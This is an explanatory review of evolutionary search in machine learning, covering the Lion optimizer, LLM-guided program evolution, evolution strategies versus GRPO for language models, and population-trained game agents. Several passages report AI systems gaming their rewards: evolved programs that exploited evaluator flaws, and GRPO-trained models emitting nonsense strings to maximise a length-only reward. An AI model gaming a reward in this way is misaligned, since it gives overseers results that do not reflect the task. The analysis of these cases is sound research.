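*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar search to the optimiser, the part of the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The search started from AdamW, the most common optimiser, written as a short program. Mutations inserted, deleted or modified statements using 45 mathematical functions.

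The search limited compute by having each candidate train a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The models people wanted to train could need more than 10,000 times as much compute. In many runs, fitness kept rising while the programs got worse at training larger models, and in half of 50 runs this began early. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

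The result was Lion. For each weight w, with current gradient g and a running average of past gradients m, one step is

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets a gentle pull towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from that pull every weight moves by the same amount. Suppose m is 0.02 and g is −0.5. Then 0.9m + 0.1g is −0.032, so u is −1 and the weight goes up by η. The stored average drops only to about 0.015 and stays positive. Lion can therefore respond quickly to a new gradient while keeping a long memory of old ones.

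The program the search produced was much messier. It contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, and instead of using the sign function, it divided a number by the square root of its own square. Chen and colleagues removed the superfluous parts, checked that performance did not drop, and rewrote the rest in its simplest form.

The final rule is short enough that people could work out some of its properties. Its steps are larger overall than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate and a larger λ. It stores one running average per weight instead of two, which let the researchers train one image model on 8 chips where AdamW needed at least 16. They suggest that Lion is accurate because the sign function adds noise, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. One image network fit its training data worse under Lion than under AdamW but scored 77.44% on validation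 images, compared with 75.48% for AdamW. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

Lion's advantage was only 0.11 percentage points with ResNet-50, an older type of image network. It shrank with small batches and was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that the abrupt jump in the sign function can prevent some models from converging. A later version, RLion, uses a smooth arctangent instead.

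### Mutations from a language model

Random edits to code are wasteful. By the end of the Lion searches, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve replaces random edits with suggestions from large language models, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe how both systems work:

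1. A person writes an evaluator that scores programs, a first program, and a description of the problem with some advice.
2. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and returns pieces of code to replace in the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program enters the database, which discards low-ranked programs when it is full. The ranking can take variety into account as well as score.

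The language model's own weights stay fixed in AlphaEvolve. Evolution acts on the programs, and the model supplies the mutations.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on several. In its usual mode, it evolves programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, so one slow call to the language model can set off millions of fast trials. In another mode, each program has to give a construction that works for many problem sizes, which is harder but produces results that are easier to interpret.

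Language-model agents can also revise training code, as they do in Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026) and in PostTrainBench (2026), a benchmark for such agents. This need not be evolution in the full sense. An agent that edits a single version and keeps each change that raises the score is hill climbing, because it has no population of competing versions.

The choice of language model affects both the cost of a search and its results. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a far more expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only strong models sometimes did worse than mixing in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

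Human advice could matter just as much. One problem was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, a set of points with certain lines running through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets clearly larger than the best known. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. More generally, it always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

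Wang and colleagues showed that a small language model can also produce strong results in evolutionary program search. They tested ThetaEvolve on fitting 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best human result was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.63586. ThetaEvolve reached 2.63598 with an open model of eight billion weights and a much larger program database than OpenEvolve's. While selection acts on the programs, ThetaEvolve can also train the language model that mutates them, using gradient descent with rewards based on the programs' scores. This gave better results than search alone, and the trained model was also better at improving programs for other problems.

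### When random search is enough

None of these successes shows by itself that evolution was necessary. If a large share of the candidates in a search space are good, almost any method will find one. Li and Talwalkar tested this for architectures in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). Their baseline used selection but no mutation or inheritance. It trained random architectures briefly, continued training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated the process.

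On a standard language-modelling dataset, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, where lower values mean better predictions. The published results were 56.3 for ENAS, a search based on reinforcement learning, and 55.7 for DARTS, which uses gradients. An earlier random baseline reached only 59.4, but it tried just eight architectures, while Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 with about the same total computation as DARTS. In another version, all random architectures shared one set of weights, which reduced the computation needed to compare them. This version reached 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in the next, so chance alone could change the ranking of these methods. A hand-designed network scored 54.4.

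ENAS and DARTS are not evolutionary, so this is only indirect evidence about evolution. However, Li and Talwalkar note that earlier comparisons between evolution and random search trained every random architecture fully. Stopping the bad ones early would have let random search try many more.

Evolution has a clear advantage over random search when the search space consists of whole programs. In the *AutoML-Zero* experiments, only about one random program in ten million beat ordinary linear regression on a simple regression task, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. The gap widened on harder tasks until random search found nothing. Evolution can build on partial solutions in such a space, whereas random search has to find a whole solution at once.

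Similarly, in the Lion search by Chen and colleagues, the best of two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat both random search and a search that tuned AdamW's constants, although each had four times as much computing power. But evolution started from AdamW and could change its structure, whereas random search did not start from AdamW and the tuning runs could change only its constants. Some of evolution's advantage may therefore come from AdamW's design. A baseline that made random edits to AdamW without accumulating them would have helped separate the effect of evolution from that of the starting point.

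### Language-model search on equal budgets

A language model can produce good solutions even in independent attempts, because it has already learned a lot about programming and mathematics. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that simple methods performed comparably to elaborate evolutionary systems in several domains. They warn that an apparent improvement can come from expert knowledge in the set-up rather than from the search.

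Two papers from one team at IBM examined this in more detail in September and October 2026. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks with the same language model, GPT-5 mini, repeating every combination 40 times with 200 proposed programs per run. Many papers report only one run, which the results suggest is unreliable. On a task about sending data between cloud servers cheaply, a system called EvoX came last when judged by one run and first when judged by the best of 40. On another task, one system stopped improving after 40 proposals per run, so more runs would have been a better use of the budget.

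The second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), compared evolution with independent sampling, where the model writes each program from the task description alone and the best one is the final result. Both methods use the same model, task description and evaluator, but an evolutionary system builds on earlier programs.

Researchers usually give evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of proposals. But an evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, so each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens.

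Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, as a range across the three evolutionary systems. A value of 1 means the two best scores were equal.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
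|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Sending data between cloud servers | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. All three exceptions were on the Heilbronn problem, where refining a good program keeps raising the score for a long time. So on four of the five tasks, most of the final score came from what the model could already write in a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much more from evolution on the same practical tasks, so how much selection contributes depends on the model as well as the task.

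These margins probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, and by then evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged proposals. Its scores were still rising, while those from sampling had almost levelled off.

A small percentage difference can also be important. In circle packing, a 4% margin is about 0.1 in the sum of radii, more than fifty times the gap between the best human packing and AlphaEvolve's. Independent sampling would be good enough for someone who wants a decent packing, but in these tests it fell well short of a record.

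None of the five tasks involved training a neural network. When the evolving program is training code, each evaluation requires a training run, which can take far more compute than generating the program. A fair comparison would also have to give both methods the same amount of training.

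## How networks found by selection differ from networks found by gradient descent

In population-based training and most architecture searches, gradient descent still trains the weights. Evolution strategies (ES) change the weights without it. Researchers can therefore train copies of the same model on the same task, one with ES and one with gradient descent, and compare the results.

### What a gradient and a score reveal

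One gradient calculation for a network with a billion weights gives a billion numbers, one per weight, but requires a differentiable objective. Selection can use any measurable outcome, but each candidate gets a single score, which doesn't show which weights were responsible for it.

Reinforcement learning by gradient descent falls somewhere in between, because the reward need not be differentiable. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the words in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. Like ES, GRPO learns from random variation, but in the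 model's words rather than its weights.

Because PBT combines selection with gradient descent, results about networks trained by ES may not apply to it at all.

### One ES update

ES starts with weights θ and draws N random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, each with one normally distributed number per weight. It scores the N perturbed networks θ + σε_n, where σ sets the size of the perturbation, and calls their scores R_n. The update is

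θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ R_n ε_n

where α is the learning rate. Perturbations that scored well pull the weights further in their direction. In practice, researchers usually rescale the scores to an average of 0, so perturbations with below-average scores push the weights away. ES then discards all N networks and draws new ones around the updated weights. In PBT, by contrast, a winning network survives intact.

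Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its reward is a broad hill, 6 − 3|w − 2|, with a top of 6 at w = 2. On the side of the hill, at w = 1, a narrow peak reaches 10 but drops back to the hill within about 0.1 on either side. If the model starts at w = 1, following the gradient keeps it there, because any small step lowers the reward. Now suppose ES uses σ = 0.5 and happens to draw these four perturbations:

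| ε | Perturbed weight | Reward R | R × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The average of the last column is 3.75, so with α = 0.1 the weight moves to 1.375. ES has moved the weight off the highest point because none of the four copies landed on it.

### Why averaging can favour a broad peak

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the general rule. If F(θ) is the reward at weights θ, ES on average climbs a smoothed version of it:

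F_σ(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε) over all random ε

In the example with σ = 0.5, this average is about 3.5 at the narrow peak and 4.9 at the top of the hill, so ES moves toward the hill. With σ = 0.02, almost every copy stays on the narrow peak, and the averages are about 8.9 and 6.0. How strongly ES favors broad peaks therefore depends on the size of the perturbations relative to the width of the peak.

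Because of this preference, ES misses the narrow peak and ends up with a reward of about 6 when 10 was available. That is worthwhile if the peak is a fragile trick, but not if it is a real solution that needs precise weights.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) compared evolution strategies (ES) with a finite-difference method, which also perturbs weights, but only slightly, to estimate the slope at one point. On a network with nearly 167,000 weights, ES produced models that coped better with random changes to their weights, according to a summary of the experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026). Lehman and colleagues also found this advantage over gradient-based reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task. However, a model that tolerates changes to its weights won't necessarily tolerate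 unfamiliar inputs.

### ES on language models

Until recently, most researchers thought evolution strategies (ES) could not train models with billions of weights, because random perturbations would almost never point in a useful direction. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more perturbed copies per update for networks with a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues successfully trained models with up to eight billion weights using 30 copies per update. They suggest that fairly few directions may matter in a pretrained model.

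The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every method used 200 training puzzles and the same total number of scored answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 2,000 other puzzles. One column shows an early implementation of GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and the next shows the best of the five reinforcement-learning set-ups.

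| Model | Before training | Early GRPO | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

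ES won on every model with one fixed group of settings, but its lead depended heavily on the quality of the competing implementation. On the smallest Qwen model, switching to a stronger competing implementation closed most of the gap. The two strongest ones ran with a software library's default settings, so more tuning might have improved them further.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code but got a different ranking. GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. Qiu and colleagues had measured a similar 16.8% for ES on that model, so the two groups' results differ mainly for GRPO, which scored more than twice as high in the replication.

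In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found the reverse ranking on a newer model with four billion weights, which they trained separately on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 300 updates, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks. With 100 updates, it beat GRPO on three but scored lower on chemistry, 68.1% to 74.9%. ES is evidently competitive with GRPO, but neither is consistently more accurate.

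### Training for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also compared how the two methods behave when the reward leaves out something important. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to give concise answers, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The training data consisted of two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The scoring ignored correctness, so a model could get full marks on the first question with any single character.

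Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when training had no penalty, or only a weak one, for moving away from the original model. This penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. A stronger penalty prevented the nonsense. The researchers used no such penalty with ES and saw no nonsense from it.

Each setting was run four times. The table gives averages and standard deviations on eight new questions, with rewards rescaled so that the best possible reward is 1.

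| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty* | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01* | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

The asterisks mark settings where some models produced nonsense. Qiu and colleagues left those models out of the table without reporting how many there were, so the two starred rows describe only the runs that went well.

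ES was more consistent than GRPO, though perhaps by less than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They say that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times as high, but that ratio compares the largest GRPO value with the smallest ES value. The closest pair, 0.038 and 0.008, differs by a factor of about five, and estimates from four runs are imprecise.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of nonsense. GRPO tries individual words at random, so it has many chances to find one that exploits the reward, and it then reinforces that word. ES scores a whole neighbourhood of weights, and they think the models near one that exploits the reward usually score worse. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their broader theory of why the methods behave differently.

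The second explanation also applies only to fragile exploits. If many nearby models produce short nonsense, the exploit is a broad peak, and averaging doesn't discourage it. The experiment is also small, with four ES runs at each of three settings. If ES produced nonsense in a fifth of runs on average, all twelve would still be clean about 7% of the time.

The paper's impact statement suggests that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical safeguards. Two training questions are weak evidence for that claim, and the researchers did not test safeguards.

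### A wider range of correct answers

Ba and colleagues instead looked at how many problems a model can solve if it gets several attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is correct, and Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen is. Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@16. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@16 is over 99%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and cuts it to 1% on the second, Pass@1 rises to about 46% but Pass@16 falls to about 57%.

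When three models were trained on school mathematics problems, GRPO left both Pass@16 and Pass@32 below the original model's scores in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES raised average Pass@1, Pass@16 and Pass@32, though its Pass@1 gains were smaller than GRPO's. The two methods used about the same amount of computation.

The model's answers also became less varied during training with GRPO, while their variety changed little with ES. Methods like GRPO often reinforce answers the model is already likely to give, a known problem that makes rarer correct answers harder to reach.

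Ba and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a varied population helps. If one model has a 90% chance of solving a problem and another has a 10% chance, one attempt from each will solve it 91% of the time. Two attempts from a model with the average chance, 50%, will solve it only 75% of the time. But ES ends with only one model, so the argument also has to assume that the update passes enough of the population's success on to that model, and the experiments support the conclusion better than the proof does.

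### Large changes that mostly do nothing

The clearest difference between the methods is in the weights. Hoy and colleagues trained one copy of a model with ES and another with GRPO on their four tasks in sequence. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2–4% for ES.

A random walk explains nearly all of that distance. Most directions in the space of weights have almost no effect on the reward. In those directions, the scores are unrelated to the perturbations, and the ES update simply adds the average of N random numbers to each weight. With rescaled scores, the expected distance after T updates is approximately

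distance = α × √(d × T / N)

where d is the number of weights. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 updates per task, on a model with about four billion weights. The formula gives 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00.

So the distance is a poor measure of how much the model learned. Most of the update is noise, and only a small part is useful. Ba and colleagues used a different method and found that keeping only the larger weight changes preserved the improvement on the task, which is consistent with this.

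The two trained models also behaved more similarly than the distance between them suggests. Hoy and colleagues mixed the models' weights in different proportions, and the mixtures performed about as well as the originals or better. If the two solutions had been incompatible, the mixtures would probably have done much worse.

### Does the drift cause forgetting?

Random drift may still damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. This fits the random-walk account, in which drift continues after the model has stopped learning, but the test covers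 only one model and one previously learned ability.

Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results. Over the four tasks, ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. They limited ES to 100 updates per task because 300 caused sharp losses on tasks the model had learned earlier.

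Ba and colleagues attribute forgetting to overfitting on small training sets and argue that large weight changes need not be harmful. In their experiments, ES mostly preserved other abilities under suitable training settings. The two studies that found forgetting used only 200 examples per task, but in both, models trained with GRPO on equally small sets did not forget in the same way, so the size of the training set cannot be the whole explanation. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, accuracy on other tests fell in much the same way as it did along the ES direction. Drift is therefore a plausible cause, at least when training continues for too long.

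A direct test would vary the training set and the amount of drift separately. The formula suggests that using four times as many perturbed copies per update should halve the distance the network drifts at random. Changing the number of copies while holding the training data fixed would show whether forgetting falls as drift does, although a larger population would also make the useful part of each update more accurate.

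### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can also give identical outputs but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Each internal neuron also has a value at every position, so researchers can display those values as an image and see how the network builds up the picture.

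Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software mutated the networks behind them. The networks started small, and mutation gradually added neurons and connections. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They also used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, to train another network to produce the same image.

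The internal images showed that the evolved network used a few coherent parts, while the trained one had a disorganised structure that Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces that do the same job. "Entangled" means that unrelated concepts interfere with each other. In an image generator, for instance, changing the neurons that control hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

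Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how the pictures changed. Varying a weight altered the underlying concepts much more cleanly in the evolved networks. The researchers hypothesise that large models trained by gradient descent are fractured too, and that this limits how well the models generalise and keep learning.

The experiment doesn't establish that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent, because the two processes differed in their goals, their intermediate steps and how the architectures developed, as well as in how they changed the weights. The Picbreeder visitors kept whatever looked interesting at each step, without aiming for a skull, so the lineage passed through many earlier images that people had also found worth keeping. Gradient descent had the finished image as a fixed target from the start.

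Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one. They expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to produce fractured networks too, and cite earlier evolutionary experiments. Hyperparameter searches usually have such an objective, so the Picbreeder result gives no reason to expect tidier networks from them. Training a network by gradient descent on each image in the skull's lineage in turn would help separate the effect of the image sequence from that of the search method. If the resulting network were tidy, the sequence would matter more than the method used.

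### Generalisation without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023), networks found without gradient descent were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by SGD when there were few training examples. One method drew random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly. Another adjusted weights by trial and error. If gradient descent had a special influence on what networks learn, one would expect the networks found without it to do worse.

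This suggests that a network's architecture and training data account for much of its ability to generalise, whichever method finds the weights. But the experiment only works on a small scale. If random networks have an even chance of labelling each example correctly, only about one in a million will get all of 20 examples right, and with 100 examples the search would be hopeless.

This result is compatible with the Picbreeder result because Chiang and colleagues measured accuracy, while Kumar and colleagues examined internal structure. Chiang and colleagues also used the same fixed goal for every network, which was to fit the training examples. Their comparison therefore leaves open whether the difference between the two skulls came more from the goal than from the use of gradients.

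## Unexpected strategies in agents trained as populations

The best-known unexpected strategies in population-trained agents come from games in which the agents play with and against each other. In these games, the population provides each agent's teammates and opponents, as well as the candidates that the outer loop selects from. Agents can meet varied opponents without any selection, so a strategy that appears in such a population may have developed without any contribution from the outer loop.

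### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by carrying the flag from the opponents' base to their own base while their team's flag is there. Players can also tag an opponent, who then drops any flag and returns to base after a delay. The agents see a low-resolution first-person image and choose an action 15 times a second.

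That makes 4,500 actions per game, and the final result gives little information about which ones helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trained each network to maximise this reward. In the outer loop, PBT adjusted the 13 reward weights and other settings to raise the chance of winning. The starting weights were random in size, but positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it, so PBT only had to find how much each event mattered.

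Thirty agents trained in parallel, each for about 450,000 games, or a little over four years of play. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and drew three others, favouring those of similar skill. It measured skill with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. An agent evenly matched with the first was about seven times as likely to be drawn as one the first would beat five times out of six.

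The ratings also served as the measure of fitness. An agent that fell too far behind another copied the other's network, internal rewards and settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent trained for 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

In tournaments with 40 human players, on maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Quick reactions explain part of this advantage. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds and landed 80% of their tags, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for humans. But when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still beat a team of scripted bots more often than humans did.

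Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, did better than the other humans. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they won consistently by working out the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they still won only 25% of the time after twelve hours.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the agent. In plain self-play, where copies of one network fill all four positions, an agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. The table shows how other versions did on a test of navigation and teamwork, in which two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents.

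| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, rewards from the game's standard points | 9 |
| PBT, rewards from the game's standard points | 14 |
| PBT, evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| PBT, evolved internal rewards, two-speed network | 37 |

The step from 9 to 14 combines several changes, any of which could have helped. PBT trained thirty networks instead of one, which took far more computation, and it added varied teammates, matchmaking by skill, tuning and selection.

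Some of the improvement from 14 to 23 may come from a better list of rewards rather than from evolving them. Quake's standard points include no penalty when the opponents capture a flag, whereas the agents with evolving rewards had one from the start. A population that kept its random starting rewards throughout would have shown how much evolution added.

The largest increase, from 23 to 37, came from a human-designed network in which one part updates at every step and another updates more slowly, though PBT tuned the extra settings this network introduced. No version kept thirty agents playing each other with selection switched off.

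### Camping, following and defending

To find out what the agents were doing, the researchers recorded 1,000 games for each type of agent and cut them into two-second clips. They described every moment of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was visible or who held each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers then looked at the groups and recognised several familiar tactics:

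- *Opponent base camping* means waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. It emerged early in training.
- *Teammate following* means staying close to a teammate who is carrying the flag. It became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- *Home base defence* means guarding the team's own flag. It was most common late in training.

The algorithm found these groups without looking for any particular tactic, although people chose the 56 facts and interpreted the results. Nobody had programmed the tactics, and the networks started with random weights. It is less clear whether each tactic improved the score, because how often agents used a tactic doesn't show how much it contributed to winning. Following may have helped for a while and then stopped being useful as the other agents improved. Human players already knew all three tactics. The agents' mix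 of behaviours was closest to that of humans after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

Home base defence is the strategy that the outer loop most plausibly helped to produce. Late in training, the internal penalty for conceding a capture had doubled, and defence became more common at around the same time. Perhaps agents with larger penalties won more games, so selection spread those penalties and reinforcement learning trained the agents to defend. But stronger attackers could also have made defence more useful, regardless of the penalty. A new run with the penalty fixed at its early value would distinguish these explanations.

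Camping appeared only in agents with the two-speed network, which suggests that the network design contributed to it. Agents with a simpler network were trained in the same kind of population, also with evolved rewards, but did not camp, so selection alone was not enough to produce it.

### Passing in simulated football

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used PBT to train 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. The players had simple round bodies that could accelerate, turn and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds, and the program drew all four players at random from the population. As in Capture the Flag, Elo ratings determined which agents copied others.

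The outer loop evolved the weights on four rewards: scoring, conceding, moving towards the ball, and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. None of these rewards was for passing. The outer loop also evolved discount factors, which determine how much future rewards count. The players act every 0.05 seconds, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 steps ahead. That goal counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13% of its full value, with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 82% with a factor of 0.999.

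In one version, each reward had its own discount factor. The discount factors for goals and for moving the ball towards goal rose during training, so the agents learned to plan further ahead. The discount factor for moving towards the ball evolved to favour short-term returns, and the weight on that reward soon fell relative to the others. The penalty for conceding a goal dropped towards zero at first, then rose again late in training, as the agents learned to attack and later to defend. In Capture the Flag, the same penalty also grew late in training.

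Since PBT can also spread a setting by chance, Liu and colleagues ran one experiment with three random seeds. The learning rate of the critic, the network that predicts future rewards, fell in all three runs, which suggests that selection was acting on it. When a setting changes less consistently across runs, they take this as a sign that it matters less.

Match statistics are part of the evidence for cooperation. At first, both teammates chased the ball and crowded around it. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while the total number of passes stayed about the same.

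The researchers also measured how much each player's decisions depended on its teammate. At each step, they replaced the teammate's position in the player's input with ten other possible positions and measured how far the player's action probabilities shifted. The teammate's position had a growing effect from about 5 billion training steps onwards, and for a long time it mattered more than either opponent's position.

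Finally, the researchers tested a situation where passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball with both opponents in front, and a teammate stood free on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps, 100 trials produced no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 and 56 passes, and interceptions had dropped from 90 or more to 27 or fewer. Some of the early passes were probably accidents, since the researchers say the player always tried to dribble at that stage.

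Together these tests are good evidence that the agents learned to cooperate, but the evidence that evolution was responsible is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained a basic version both with and without evolution, and the evolving agents improved quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps. However, they compared the two versions by goal difference against three fixed teams, not by passing. The evolving agents had also trained against opponents that selection had improved. Passing might have appeared without evolution, perhaps later.

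Among those three fixed teams, A usually avoided defeat against B, B against C, and C against A, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a population full of scissors, rock gets a high Elo rating and spreads, even though paper would beat it. Selection can therefore favour a strategy because it suits the current population. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) measured fitness with Nash averaging instead, which extra copies of the same strategy do not distort. The humanoid players had learned movement skills in earlier stages of training, which makes it harder to say which parts of their team play were new.

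### When selection works against cooperation

Teammates in football share the result, so an agent that helps its partner also raises its own fitness. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) studies social dilemmas, where each individual gains by being selfish but everyone does worse if all are. The outer loop evolves an extra reward term inside each agent, and the agent then learns over many games while that term stays fixed.

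Evolutionary theory predicts that this will not produce altruism if each agent has its own reward weights and meets the others at random. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping a partner, the partner gains 3, and half the agents have an internal reward that makes them help. The table shows their average fitness under three schemes.

| Scheme | Helpers | Non-helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners, individual score | 0.5 | 1.5 |
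| Partners of the same type, individual score | 2 | 0 |
| Random partners, joint score of the pair | 3 | 1 |

Under the first scheme, selection removes the helpers, even though agents would score 2 each if all of them helped and nothing if none did. The other two schemes favour helping. But pairing similar agents requires a way to recognise cooperative ones, and *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* points out that agents in these games cannot normally observe honest signals of cooperativeness.

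Capture the Flag and simulated football fit the third scheme, because an agent's rating depends on how its team does. The teamwork in those experiments therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice to base fitness on team results. If the same outer loop had used individual scores, it could have selected against teamwork.

### Hide-and-seek without evolutionary tuning

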